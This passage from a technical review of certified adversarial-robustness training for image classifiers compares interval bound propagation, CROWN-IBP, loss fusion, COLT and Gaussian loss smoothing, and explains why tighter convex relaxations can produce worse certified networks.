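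Branching also lowers the bound to 2. If the first ReLU is off, the triangle relaxation of the second gives at most 2. If the first is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier has to split that case on the state of the second ReLU. The maximum is then 2 in each of the three cases. In a larger network, the number of cases can double with every further split.

The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang also lies outside the framework, and neither it nor the triangle program is always tighter than the other. Salman and colleagues describe all these alternatives as trade-offs between speed and accuracy. Training requires bounds for every image at every step, which leaves little time to compute more accurate ones.

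### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues instead gave up some of CROWN's tightness to make it fast enough for training. Full CROWN spends most of its time bounding hidden units. Their method, CROWN-IBP, leaves that work to intervals and uses CROWN only for the margins:

1. Interval propagation runs forward through the network. It gives bounds l and u for every hidden unit and a lower bound on every margin.
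2. The values of l and u determine CROWN's upper and lower lines for each unstable ReLU.
3. A single backward pass starts at the margins and substitutes these lines until only the pixels remain, which gives another lower bound on every margin.
4. For each margin, the training loss uses β × (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) × (interval bound).

Neither bound can exceed the true minimum, so their weighted average can't either. The cross-entropy on these averages is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss. As in ordinary IBP training, the objective mixes this bound with the loss on the unperturbed image, using a weight κ.

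While ε rises to its target, β falls linearly from 1 to 0, so the relaxation dominates at the start, when interval bounds are loosest. By the end, training is plain IBP, and intervals can certify the finished network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and certified with the CROWN-IBP bound, because linear relaxations had done better than intervals at that radius.

Zhang and colleagues phased out the relaxation at larger radii because they conjecture that training on a linear relaxation restricts the weights too much. On a small MNIST network, they raised ε from 0 to 0.3 and tracked the size of the weights in the second convolutional layer. With Wong and colleagues' method, the weights did not grow, and they began to shrink at around ε = 0.2, when the verified error also began to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing.

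At small radii, restricting a network somewhat helps it generalize. One CROWN-IBP network trained at ε = 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on its training digits but 5.63% on test digits. A small penalty on the absolute values of the weights lowered the verified test error to 3.60%.

#### What it costs

For a network with m layers of n units, IBP takes on the order of mn² multiplications. Full CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ because it propagates an n-by-n matrix of coefficients from every layer back to the input.

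CROWN-IBP makes only one backward pass, with one row of coefficients per class. With K classes, this takes about mKn² multiplications, K times as many as a forward pass. In a network with seven layers of 1,024 units and ten classes, CROWN-IBP needs several hundred times fewer multiplications than full CROWN.

The advantage is larger for convolutional networks. The backward pass starts from the last layer's small matrix, so it can use the standard transposed convolution on GPUs. Full CROWN has to multiply the matrices of neighbouring convolutional layers, and GPUs have no efficient operation for this.

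CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to train as IBP, well below the theoretical factor of ten, partly because it computes the extra bound only while ε is rising. On one MNIST network, training took 17 minutes with IBP, about an hour with CROWN-IBP and almost 45 hours with Wong and colleagues' method, even with random projections. On four graphics cards, the largest CIFAR-10 network took about 11 hours with IBP and 25 with CROWN-IBP.

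#### Results, and a second look at IBP

Zhang and colleagues retrained IBP on the same architectures to compare the methods directly. For each method and radius, the table gives the large network with the lowest verified error under three schedules for κ.

| Dataset | ε | IBP: test / verified error | CROWN-IBP: test / verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% / 2.75% | 1.17% / 2.24% |
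| MNIST | 0.2 | 2.12% / 4.75% | 1.82% / 4.13% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.12% / 8.47% | 1.82% / 7.02% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 2.74% / 14.80% | 2.17% / 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 39.22% / 55.19% | 28.48% / 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.43% / 70.81% | 54.02% / 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 68.97% / 78.12% | 66.06% / 76.80% |

CROWN-IBP has lower verified error in every row and lower test error in all but one. The biggest difference is at 2/255, where the methods also use different bounds for certification. Interval bounds are a weak check at that radius, so CROWN-IBP's advantage there may come mostly from using a better check.

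The attack results show that no verifier could bring the retrained IBP network's verified error down to the CROWN-IBP network's at 2/255. PGD fools the IBP network on 50.40% of images, so its verified error must be at least that high, while the CROWN-IBP network's is 46.03%. The same argument works at 8/255, where PGD fools the IBP network on 68.73% of images. It fails on MNIST at ε = 0.3, because the IBP network's PGD error of 6.78% is slightly below the CROWN-IBP network's verified error of 7.02%.

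At 2/255, CROWN-IBP also matched the 46.11% verified error of Wong and colleagues' residual network, with a test error about three points lower. It was the first interval-based method to do so.

The gain at 8/255 depends on the baseline. CROWN-IBP is almost four points better than the retrained IBP network, but only 1.5 points better than Gowal and colleagues' published result, which relied on an extra adversarial loss. In the retraining, a slightly different schedule, with smaller batches and later cuts in the learning rate, also lowered IBP's own verified error by about a point.

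The best training schedule also differed between the methods. On MNIST, training for longer lowered CROWN-IBP's verified error at ε = 0.4 from 12.84% to 12.06% but made IBP one or two percentage points worse, so each method was trained with the schedule that worked better for it.

For smaller networks, CROWN-IBP's main benefit over IBP was reliability. Across the eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks, the worst verified error was 97.93% with IBP and 76.66% with CROWN-IBP. The medians were much closer, at 75.59% and 74.69% respectively.

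### Loss fusion

The factor of K is tolerable with ten classes but not with hundreds. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed it by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding every margin first.

For margins mⱼ over the wrong classes, the cross-entropy loss is log S, with

S = 1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ).

Their technique, loss fusion, treats the single number S as the network's output. An exponential is convex, so over any interval it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Replacing each exponential with that line gives an upper bound on S that is linear in the margins. The backward pass then needs only one row of coefficients, regardless of the number of classes. The computation grows with network size at the same rate as an ordinary forward pass or IBP.

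Fusion can also tighten the bound on the loss, which is ln S, where S = 1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) if there are two wrong classes with margins m₁ and m₂. For example, let m₁ = 1 + x and m₂ = 1 − x, with x anywhere in [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 0, so bounding them separately gives S ≤ 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and a loss of about 1.10. But the margins always add up to 2, so they can't both be 0. For m between 0 and 2, e^(−m) is at most 1 − 0.432m. Adding this bound for both margins gives S ≤ 3 − 0.432 × 2 ≈ 2.14 and a loss of about 0.76, which is the true worst case.

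Xu and colleagues prove that the fused loss is never looser than the separate one when both start from the same bounds on the margins. But in training, fusion takes those bounds from intervals, while the original CROWN-IBP computes them with its backward pass, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that fusion tightens the loss in practice.

Xu and colleagues built fusion into auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes linear bounds for any network written in the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Earlier researchers had derived bounds by hand for each architecture. The library works backwards through the network's operations, much as automatic differentiation does, and replaces each one with linear bounds in terms of its inputs. Xu and colleagues used the same code to train several standard image architectures and language models.

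The table compares the verified errors of IBP and fused CROWN-IBP. Tiny ImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255: fused | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: IBP | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 69.56% | 66.62% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| DenseNet | 69.59% | 67.57% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 70.04% | 67.77% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
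| ResNeXt | 70.41% | 68.25% | 87.70% | 86.95% |

The relaxation helps in every case, by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and by about one on Tiny ImageNet. Architecture matters less than one might expect. On CIFAR-10, the plain convolutional network has the lowest error, as a plain network did in Mirman and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. On Tiny ImageNet, the WideResNet is clearly the best.

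On ImageNet images downscaled to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, a fused WideResNet reached a verified error of 91.27% at 1/255, compared with the 93.87% that Gowal and colleagues had reported with IBP. The share of certified images rose from about 6% to almost 9%, while the test error stayed near 84%. The networks may differ in size, so the relaxation may not account for the whole improvement.

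Fusion saved time and memory. With the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, one pass over the data took 12 seconds with ordinary training, 22 with IBP, 56 with unfused CROWN-IBP and 33 with the fused version. Fusion also cut memory use from 20.5 gigabytes to 10.3. On Tiny ImageNet, every network ran out of memory without fusion, and training with it took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as with IBP.

### Adversarial training inside a relaxation

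In 2020, Balunović and Vechev introduced a different combination, convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), which uses a relaxation to define a region and then runs an attack inside it. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes COLT as a sequence of stages.

COLT begins with ordinary adversarial training on perturbed images. It then freezes the first layer and computes a convex region that contains every output this layer can produce from inputs in the ball. PGD searches that region for the point with the highest loss, and the remaining layers train on the point it finds. The next stage freezes another layer, and so on through the network. At the start of each stage, training shifts gradually from the previous stage's loss to the new one.

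*Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) adopts the same layerwise training and represents the region as a zonotope, with the same slope for unstable ReLUs as DeepZ. This makes the attack simple to run, because PGD can change the zonotope's error terms directly and clip them to [−1, 1].

The points that PGD finds are called latent adversarial examples, and they may not correspond to any image. Training on them still makes sense for certification, because if the remaining layers classify the whole region correctly, the full network classifies the whole ball correctly. In the early stages, many layers remain and the attack may miss the worst point. Once only one affine layer remains, each margin is linear in the error terms, and its minimum is easy to compute exactly.

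The resulting loss is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true worst case, because PGD may underestimate the worst loss in the region, and the region contains points that no input in the ball can produce. A low training loss therefore does not prove robustness, and the trained network still needs a verifier.

The attack loss does not directly reward a tight region, and freezing a layer prevents later stages from correcting its weights. COLT relies on regularisation terms to keep the regions small. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) argues that the attack loss cannot keep them small. In its experiments, loose regions contained many strong latent adversarial examples far from the boundary, so training against these examples did not necessarily shrink the region. Its method adds an explicit loss computed from bounds.

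COLT did best at small radii, where *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* describes COLT's results as state of the art. Xu and colleagues quote a test error of 48.3% and a verified error of 72.5% for COLT on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. CROWN-IBP's test error at that radius was almost six points higher, but its verified error was more than five points lower.

The procedure is also laborious, since each stage requires another round of PGD training with its own perturbation radius and regularisation strength. To build the regions, COLT needs l and u for the units in the frozen layers, and computing such bounds with a linear relaxation was already the slowest part of Wong and Kolter's method.

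### Making interval training start well

CROWN-IBP had shown that much of IBP's difficulty came at the beginning of training, but both CROWN-IBP and its fused version still needed long schedules. The fused version took 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with ε increasing during 900 of them. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found two causes of the early difficulty that they could address without a linear relaxation.

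The initial weights are one of them. Suppose that a layer's weights are random with mean zero, and that each unit has n inputs. Interval propagation multiplies the incoming widths by the absolute values of the weights and adds them up. A ReLU then removes half of the width on average. From one layer to the next, the expected width therefore grows by a factor of

(n/2) × (average absolute weight).

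Shi and colleagues call this factor the difference gain. With Xavier initialisation, a widely used default, the gain equals √n/4. A 3-by-3 convolution with 64 input channels has n = 576 and a gain of 6, so five such layers widen the intervals by a factor of almost 8,000. One fully connected layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs and a gain of 45.25.

Standard initialisations use weights of around 1/√n, which keep ordinary signals at a steady size because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Interval widths don't cancel, so they need weights of around 1/n. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the gain exactly 1.

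The other cause is that IBP turns too many units off. A unit that is off throughout the ball always outputs zero, so its interval has no width and doesn't loosen the bounds in later layers. Training on interval bounds therefore favours such units, even though they no longer help with classification and pass no gradient back. The problem is worse when ε rises quickly.

Batch normalisation counteracts this by centring the inputs to each layer's ReLUs around zero before a learned shift and scaling. This centring had weakened Wong and colleagues' dual bound, but it helps with intervals by keeping more units active. Shi and colleagues normalise every layer, whereas earlier interval-trained networks had used normalisation in only some layers or none.

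The two remedies partly conflict, because normalisation rescales each layer's outputs and can undo some of the effect of the smaller initial weights. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, but their tests indicate that the initialisation still helps. They also add regularisers while ε is rising, to keep the intervals from widening and to balance the numbers of active and inactive units.

With these changes, interval training reached a verified error of 65.03% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after only 160 passes over the data, and 82.36% on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 after 80 passes. Both errors are lower than those of fused CROWN-IBP. With the same convolutional architecture, training took 20 to 60 times less total computation than earlier leading methods.

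### How the methods divide the work

The table lists the lowest verified error given above for each method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks differ in architecture, so small differences in error may not reflect the training method.

| Method | Use of a linear relaxation in training | Passes over the data | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retrained by Zhang and colleagues | None | 3,200 | 70.81% |
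| CROWN-IBP | Bounds the margins while ε rises | 3,200 | 66.94% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | Bounds the loss while ε rises | 2,000 | 66.62% |
| COLT | Encloses the region that PGD searches | – | 72.5% |
| IBP with Shi and colleagues' changes | None | 160 | 65.03% |

In both versions of CROWN-IBP, intervals bound all the hidden units, and the relaxation refines only the final step. At 8/255, the relaxation mainly guides training until interval bounds are tight enough to be used alone. Shi and colleagues' result suggests that better initial weights and normalisation can provide much of the same help with almost no extra computation. COLT depends more heavily on its relaxation, and it had an advantage only at small radii. CROWN-IBP also kept the relaxation to the end of training at 2/255, so intervals alone had not yet proved sufficient at that radius.

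## 2021–2025: why tighter bounds trained worse networks

By 2021, Shi and colleagues had used interval bounds alone to train networks with lower verified errors at 8/255 than the best CROWN-IBP networks. On normally trained networks, interval bounds are far looser than linear relaxations, so one would expect them to be worse for training. Jovanović and colleagues call this discrepancy the paradox of certified training. They and several other groups tried to find out which properties besides tightness make a bound good for training.

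### The paradox in figures

To score tightness, Jovanović and colleagues ran each bounding method on a small convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, using the test images at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. They plotted the percentage of images certified at each radius and used the area under the curve as the score. The area is roughly 100 times the average radius the method can certify, so IBP's score of 0.73 corresponds to a radius of about 0.007 and CROWN's 3.36 to about 0.034.

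They then trained the same architecture with each method at ε = 0.3 and certified each network with the bound used to train it. CROWN-IBP (R) is CROWN-IBP without the final shift to interval bounds, so it uses CROWN for the margins throughout training.

| Bound | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training | Accuracy under PGD after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 89.7% |
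| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 84.3% |

The networks trained with the two tightest bounds had the fewest certificates. The last column suggests that part of the difference comes from the certificates rather than the networks. The DeepZ-trained network withstands PGD on almost as many images as the IBP-trained one, but its certified accuracy with DeepZ is 17 percentage points below its accuracy under PGD, compared with only three points for the IBP-trained network with IBP. Training with IBP made the interval bounds tight, while training with DeepZ tightened DeepZ's bounds much less.

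With a perfect optimiser, a tighter method would do at least as well as a looser one. Tighter here means that, whatever the network's weights, the method certifies every image that the looser one certifies. On the weights where the looser method certifies the most images, the tighter method therefore certifies at least as many, and it does at least as well again on its own best weights.

hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet it finished three points behind, so training must have missed the better weights. (The theorem is about the best weights for a given set of images, while training minimises a loss on different images, so generalisation may also play a part.) The theorem doesn't cover CROWN or DeepZ, because neither is strictly tighter than IBP.

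Jovanović and colleagues repeated the comparison on four datasets, using a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The figures are certified accuracies.

| Dataset and network | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 74.0% | 57.0% | 70.5% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 86.8% | 83.7% | 75.4% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
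| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 40.4% | 39.6% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 30.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 52.0% | 47.1% | 40.0% | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 28.9% | 23.6% | 27.5% | 24.5% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 29.0% | 20.0% | 24.3% | 22.8% | Out of memory |

IBP is best in five of the six rows. CROWN has no CIFAR-10 result because it ran out of memory on a single graphics card, even with the small architecture of Gowal and colleagues.

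Some of the gaps are less reliable than they look. IBP's 74.0% on the fully connected MNIST network is the best of ten runs, which averaged 70.7%, about the same as the single CROWN-IBP (R) run. The MNIST networks were all trained for 200 passes over the data, but on CIFAR-10 the two CROWN-IBP and IBP runs had 3,200 passes while DeepZ and hBox had 240. The result on the convolutional MNIST network is solid. IBP averaged 86.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and neither CROWN nor DeepZ came within 15 points of that average under any of eleven changes to the initial weights, optimiser, learning rate, regularisation or amount of data.

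The paradox also depends on the radius. On the fully connected MNIST network at ε = 0.1, DeepZ certified 92.5% of images, CROWN 91.6% and IBP 89.5%. Any explanation must therefore account for why tight bounds fail mostly at large radii.

### Over-regularisation, and intervals as an ordinary network

Zhang and colleagues had conjectured that training on linear relaxations over-regularises the network, because the weights in one layer stopped growing and then shrank as ε rose. The conjecture fits the dependence on the radius. But the evidence comes from one small MNIST network, and the shrinking weights could be a result of poor training rather than its cause.

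They also remarked that IBP amounts to training a simple augmented ReLU network, which is "friendly to optimizers". A short calculation shows why. Split a weight matrix W into P, which keeps the positive entries, and N, which keeps the negative ones, so that W = P + N. If the incoming bounds are l and u, the outgoing ones are

upper: Pu + Nl + b, lower: Pl + Nu + b.

If we stack the upper and lower bounds, u and l, into one vector, propagating them through an affine layer amounts to applying a single, wider affine layer. ReLU then applies to every entry of the vector. The interval bounds are thus the outputs of a ReLU network with the same depth as the original, twice the width and tied weights. Optimisers built for ordinary ReLU networks therefore have a good chance of working on this network.

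A linear relaxation has no such equivalent. At each unstable unit it multiplies by the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights of all earlier layers. Later explanations focus on how these slopes affect the loss.

### Rough loss surfaces

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues compared the loss surfaces of IBP, CROWN-IBP (R) and CAP (Wong and Kolter's dual bound). They trained a CIFAR-10 network with each method, raising ε to 8/255 during training. Early on, when ε was small, the tighter methods had lower losses, with 0.85 for CAP and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP (R) against 1.64 for IBP. But by the end IBP did better, with a best verified error of 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for CAP and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP (R).

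At each stage they measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. Both quantities stayed small for IBP. As ε increased, CAP's gradients were unstable early on, and CROWN-IBP (R)'s were unstable midway through. When successive gradients point in different directions, a step that should lower the loss may raise it, and momentum becomes less useful because it averages past gradients.

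Lee and colleagues attribute the roughness to the linear functions behind the bounds. A relaxation bounds each score by a linear function g·x + b, whose maximum over the ball around x is g·x + ε‖g‖₁ + b. They prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two settings of the weights. The limit grows with how strongly g depends on the weights, and one of its terms is multiplied by ε. Interval bounds are constants, so g is zero and the terms that depend on it vanish.

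The theorem is only suggestive, because it gives an upper limit, and a method with a higher limit might still have a smooth loss. It also assumes that b changes smoothly with the weights, and in IBP b contains the entire bound.

As a test, Lee and colleagues designed a method meant to be both tight and smooth. Like CROWN-IBP, it uses intervals for the hidden units and a linear relaxation for the margins, but it differs in how it sets the slope of the lower line at each unstable ReLU. The slope starts at a random number between 0 and 1, moves by one large gradient step in the direction that tightens the bound, and is clipped back to that range. Most slopes end at zero, which keeps g simpler. The table gives verified errors, and its CIFAR-10 results are for the smaller of their two networks.

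| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP (R) | CAP | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.52% | 2.10% | 3.19% | 2.36% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.45% | 16.28% | 47.85% | 9.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% | 77.87% |

The new method beats IBP at every radius and comes close to the best tight method at small radii. It is both smoother and tighter than CROWN-IBP (R), so its gains can't be credited to smoothness alone. Smoothness was not enough by itself, since setting every lower slope to zero gave the smoothest loss of the variants tested but looser bounds and worse networks.

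The standard CROWN-IBP schedule replaces the relaxation with intervals as ε rises. Zhang and colleagues credited its success to the better starting point that CROWN gives, but Lee and colleagues argue that it works because it introduces the smoother interval loss before the network adapts too closely to small perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, phasing out the relaxation lowers the verified error from 73.34% to 66.94%. At 2/255 it raises the error from 46.22% to 52.26%, which fits the view that tightness matters more at small radii and smoothness at large ones.

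### Jumps in the bound

Jovanović and colleagues point out that the smoothness assumptions in this theory fail for CROWN, CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox, because their bounds can jump when a weight changes by a tiny amount. They show this with a network that has a single adjustable weight w. The input x lies in [−1, 1] and the output is

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1.

For any w between −1 and 1, the ReLU is off at x = −1, so the true minimum of y is 1. The ReLU's input ranges from l = w − 1 to u = w + 1.

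IBP bounds the ReLU's output between 0 and w + 1, so its lower bound on y is 1, which is exact. CROWN's lower line depends on whether u exceeds |l|. When w ≤ 0, it doesn't, so CROWN uses the line z ≥ 0 and also gets 1. When w > 0, CROWN uses z ≥ h, and since the lowest value of h is w − 1, the bound on y becomes w. The bound therefore jumps from 1 down to 0 as w rises above zero. DeepZ's lower line has slope (1 + w)/2, which gives the bound (1 + w²)/2.

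| w | True minimum | IBP | CROWN | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Just below w = 0, CROWN's bound is flat, so its gradient is zero and gives gradient descent no information about the nearby drop. If another part of the loss pushes w slightly above 0, the bound falls almost to zero, although the network has hardly changed.

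hBox jumps for a different reason, which the difference between two identical units, ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), makes clear. The true value is always 0. While the units are unstable, hBox bounds them separately and gets a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. Once w reaches 1, both units are always on, hBox treats them exactly, and the bound leaps to 0. This jump is an improvement, but the gradient points away from it. Below w = 1, reducing w raises the bound, so training on this bound alone would lower w until both units were always off.

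Jovanović and colleagues prove that the IBP and DeepZ bounds are continuous in the weights, so they have no jumps of this kind. In DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 as l approaches zero and to 0 as u approaches zero, so its upper and lower bounding lines merge into the exact line of a stable unit.

### Sensitivity

DeepZ trains badly even though it is continuous, so Jovanović and colleagues add a property they call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient, hold everything else fixed, and examine what kind of function of δ each bound is.

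With IBP, the bounds after the first layer are linear in δ. Later affine layers take linear combinations of these bounds, and a ReLU either keeps a bound or replaces it with zero. Every bound is therefore piecewise linear in δ and has sensitivity 1, as is also true for hBox.

With DeepZ, the slope at the first ReLU is one linear function of δ divided by another. Multiplying a linear bound by this slope gives a fraction of degree 2, like the w² in the example above. The next affine layer adds up to M such fractions, where M is the number of units in a layer, and putting them over a common denominator raises the degree to 2M. Each later ReLU triples the degree and each later affine layer multiplies it by M. With B of these later pairs of layers, the degree can reach

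2 · 3^B · M^(B+1).

CROWN has the same upper line as DeepZ, so the same formula applies. For a network with five affine layers of 400 units, B is 3 and the degree can be as high as 1.4 trillion. CROWN-IBP (R) takes l and u from interval bounds, which keeps its slopes simpler, but its degree can still reach about 51 billion.

A function of high degree can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck, but it doesn't have to, since even a polynomial of very high degree may be almost straight over the range that matters. The formula gives only a worst case and doesn't account for the sizes of the coefficients, as Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge. They show two tiny random networks on which gradient descent with CROWN or DeepZ ends at a worse bound than with IBP, but they picked the networks that best illustrated the problem, so these examples don't show that the failure is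 common.

Jovanović and colleagues' measurements on a real MNIST network are better evidence. hBox's loss had many jumps early in training, when many units were changing between stable and unstable, and fewer later, when CROWN's loss had more jumps than hBox's. Networks that had finished training with CROWN or hBox had relatively few jumps in the loss under their own bound but still performed badly. Jovanović and colleagues infer that the jumps harmed training at earlier stages, although a cause unrelated to jumps would produce the same pattern.

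### Changing the properties directly

The comparison of five bounds is correlational. IBP is the only one that is both continuous and insensitive, but it is also the only one that doesn't substitute expressions backwards through the network. Any other property unique to IBP would fit the results equally well. Continuity and insensitivity also don't rank the other four methods consistently. hBox beats DeepZ by 14 points on the convolutional MNIST network but loses to it by 7 on the fully connected one.

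Jovanović and colleagues therefore tried to fix the tighter bounds. They combined different upper and lower bounding lines for units that are on, off or unstable, and discarded the combinations that were unsound or had a strictly better alternative. Training with the resulting bounds never produced a better network than training with IBP.

The fixes tended to cause other problems. Using the line z ≥ h for every unstable unit stops CROWN from switching between lines, but creates a new jump where a unit turns off. Using z ≥ h for units that are off as well removes that jump, but makes the bound much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN. This fits the proposed explanation but can't confirm it, because each fix also changes the bound's tightness.

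A more controlled experiment loosened IBP's bounds in several ways. One version widens every interval by a fixed amount ω at both ends before each ReLU, which keeps the bounds continuous. In the other versions, the extra width at each end rises gradually from 0 to ω and then drops back to 0, repeating F times per unit of distance that the end moves. These versions are tighter than the continuous one but have jumps, which are more frequent for larger F. The table shows average certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 over four runs.

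| Extra width ω | Continuous | F = 1 | F = 100 | F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 20.1% | 11.3% |

Tiny jumps in the loss do no harm, even when there are a great many. The benefit of tighter bounds outweighs the harm from a few large jumps. Many large jumps ruin training, leaving the network at 11.3% accuracy, which it could get by giving the same answer to every image. The experiment shows that discontinuity can make training fail, but not whether the jumps in CROWN's loss are large and frequent enough to do so.

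### Averaging the loss over weight noise

Jovanović (2022) summarized this research in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* and judged it more promising to change how networks train on existing relaxations than to look for new ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) made such a change in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They smoothed the loss, which also tests the explanation. If tight bounds fail because the loss is rough, they should do better once it is smooth.

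Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights, chosen by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The smoothed loss is

L_σ(θ) = ∫ L(t) p(t − θ) dt,

where p is the density of the noise. In this formula, θ appears only inside p, which is infinitely differentiable, so the average is smooth even where L jumps. In the one-weight example, the sudden fall in CROWN's bound becomes a gradual slope spread over a distance of about σ. Smoothing also makes local optima shallower. If σ is too small, the jumps and bad optima remain, and if it is too large, the loss becomes flat or its minimum moves.

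The average can't be computed exactly for a network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. The gradient-free method, PGPE, draws random changes to the weights and computes the loss after adding each change and after subtracting it. It then adds up the changes, each weighted by the difference between its two losses. Since it uses only loss values, the estimate accounts for jumps and works even for bounds that have no usable gradient. But 256 loss values cover only 128 directions, while even the smallest networks have more than a thousand weights.

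The gradient-based method, RGS, computes ordinary gradients at a few randomly shifted weights and averages them. Two samples are enough in practice, so it only doubles the computation. But a gradient taken on either side of a jump contains no information about the jump. In the one-weight example with w = 0 and σ = 0.5, the gradient of CROWN's bound is 0 to the left of w and 1 to the right, so the average gradient is +0.5. The true slope of the smoothed bound is about −0.3 because it includes the downward jump, so RGS would move w in the wrong direction. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss.

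The first training experiments used a three-layer convolutional network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. The same complete verifier certified every network, and the figures are certified accuracies.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
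| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With ordinary gradients, IBP outperforms the alternative in all four comparisons. Weak certificates can't explain the paradox, because a complete verifier checked the networks. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the verifier certified 66.69% of images for the CROWN-trained network and an attack failed on 66.70%, so its ten-point deficit is a real difference in robustness.

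With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts, and the rise from 66.69% to 74.28% is large. But PGPE also makes IBP three to four points worse, and at the larger radii CROWN's lead over IBP is less than half a point. CROWN with PGPE beats ordinary IBP training only at the smaller radii. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, which may have put IBP at a disadvantage because interval bounds are extremely loose on such networks.

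PGPE could also train on α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that adjusts the lower slopes for each image. On a network with 1,100 weights at ε = 0.1, this combination reached 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for CROWN with PGPE and 82.46% for ordinary IBP. CROWN with ordinary gradients reached only 68.47% on that network.

For larger networks, Balauca and colleagues used RGS. The next table is for a five-layer network with 166,000 to 1.2 million weights, depending on the dataset.

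| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | – | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | – | 25.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | – | 19.73% |

At small radii, CROWN with RGS is clearly better than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it leads by 9.6 points, but CROWN with ordinary gradients already leads by 7.8, so smoothing adds less than two points. At large radii, where the paradox is strongest, IBP is still better. However, further training an IBP-trained network with CROWN and RGS raised certified accuracy from 87.71% to 88.69% on MNIST and from 29.12% to 29.25% on CIFAR-10.

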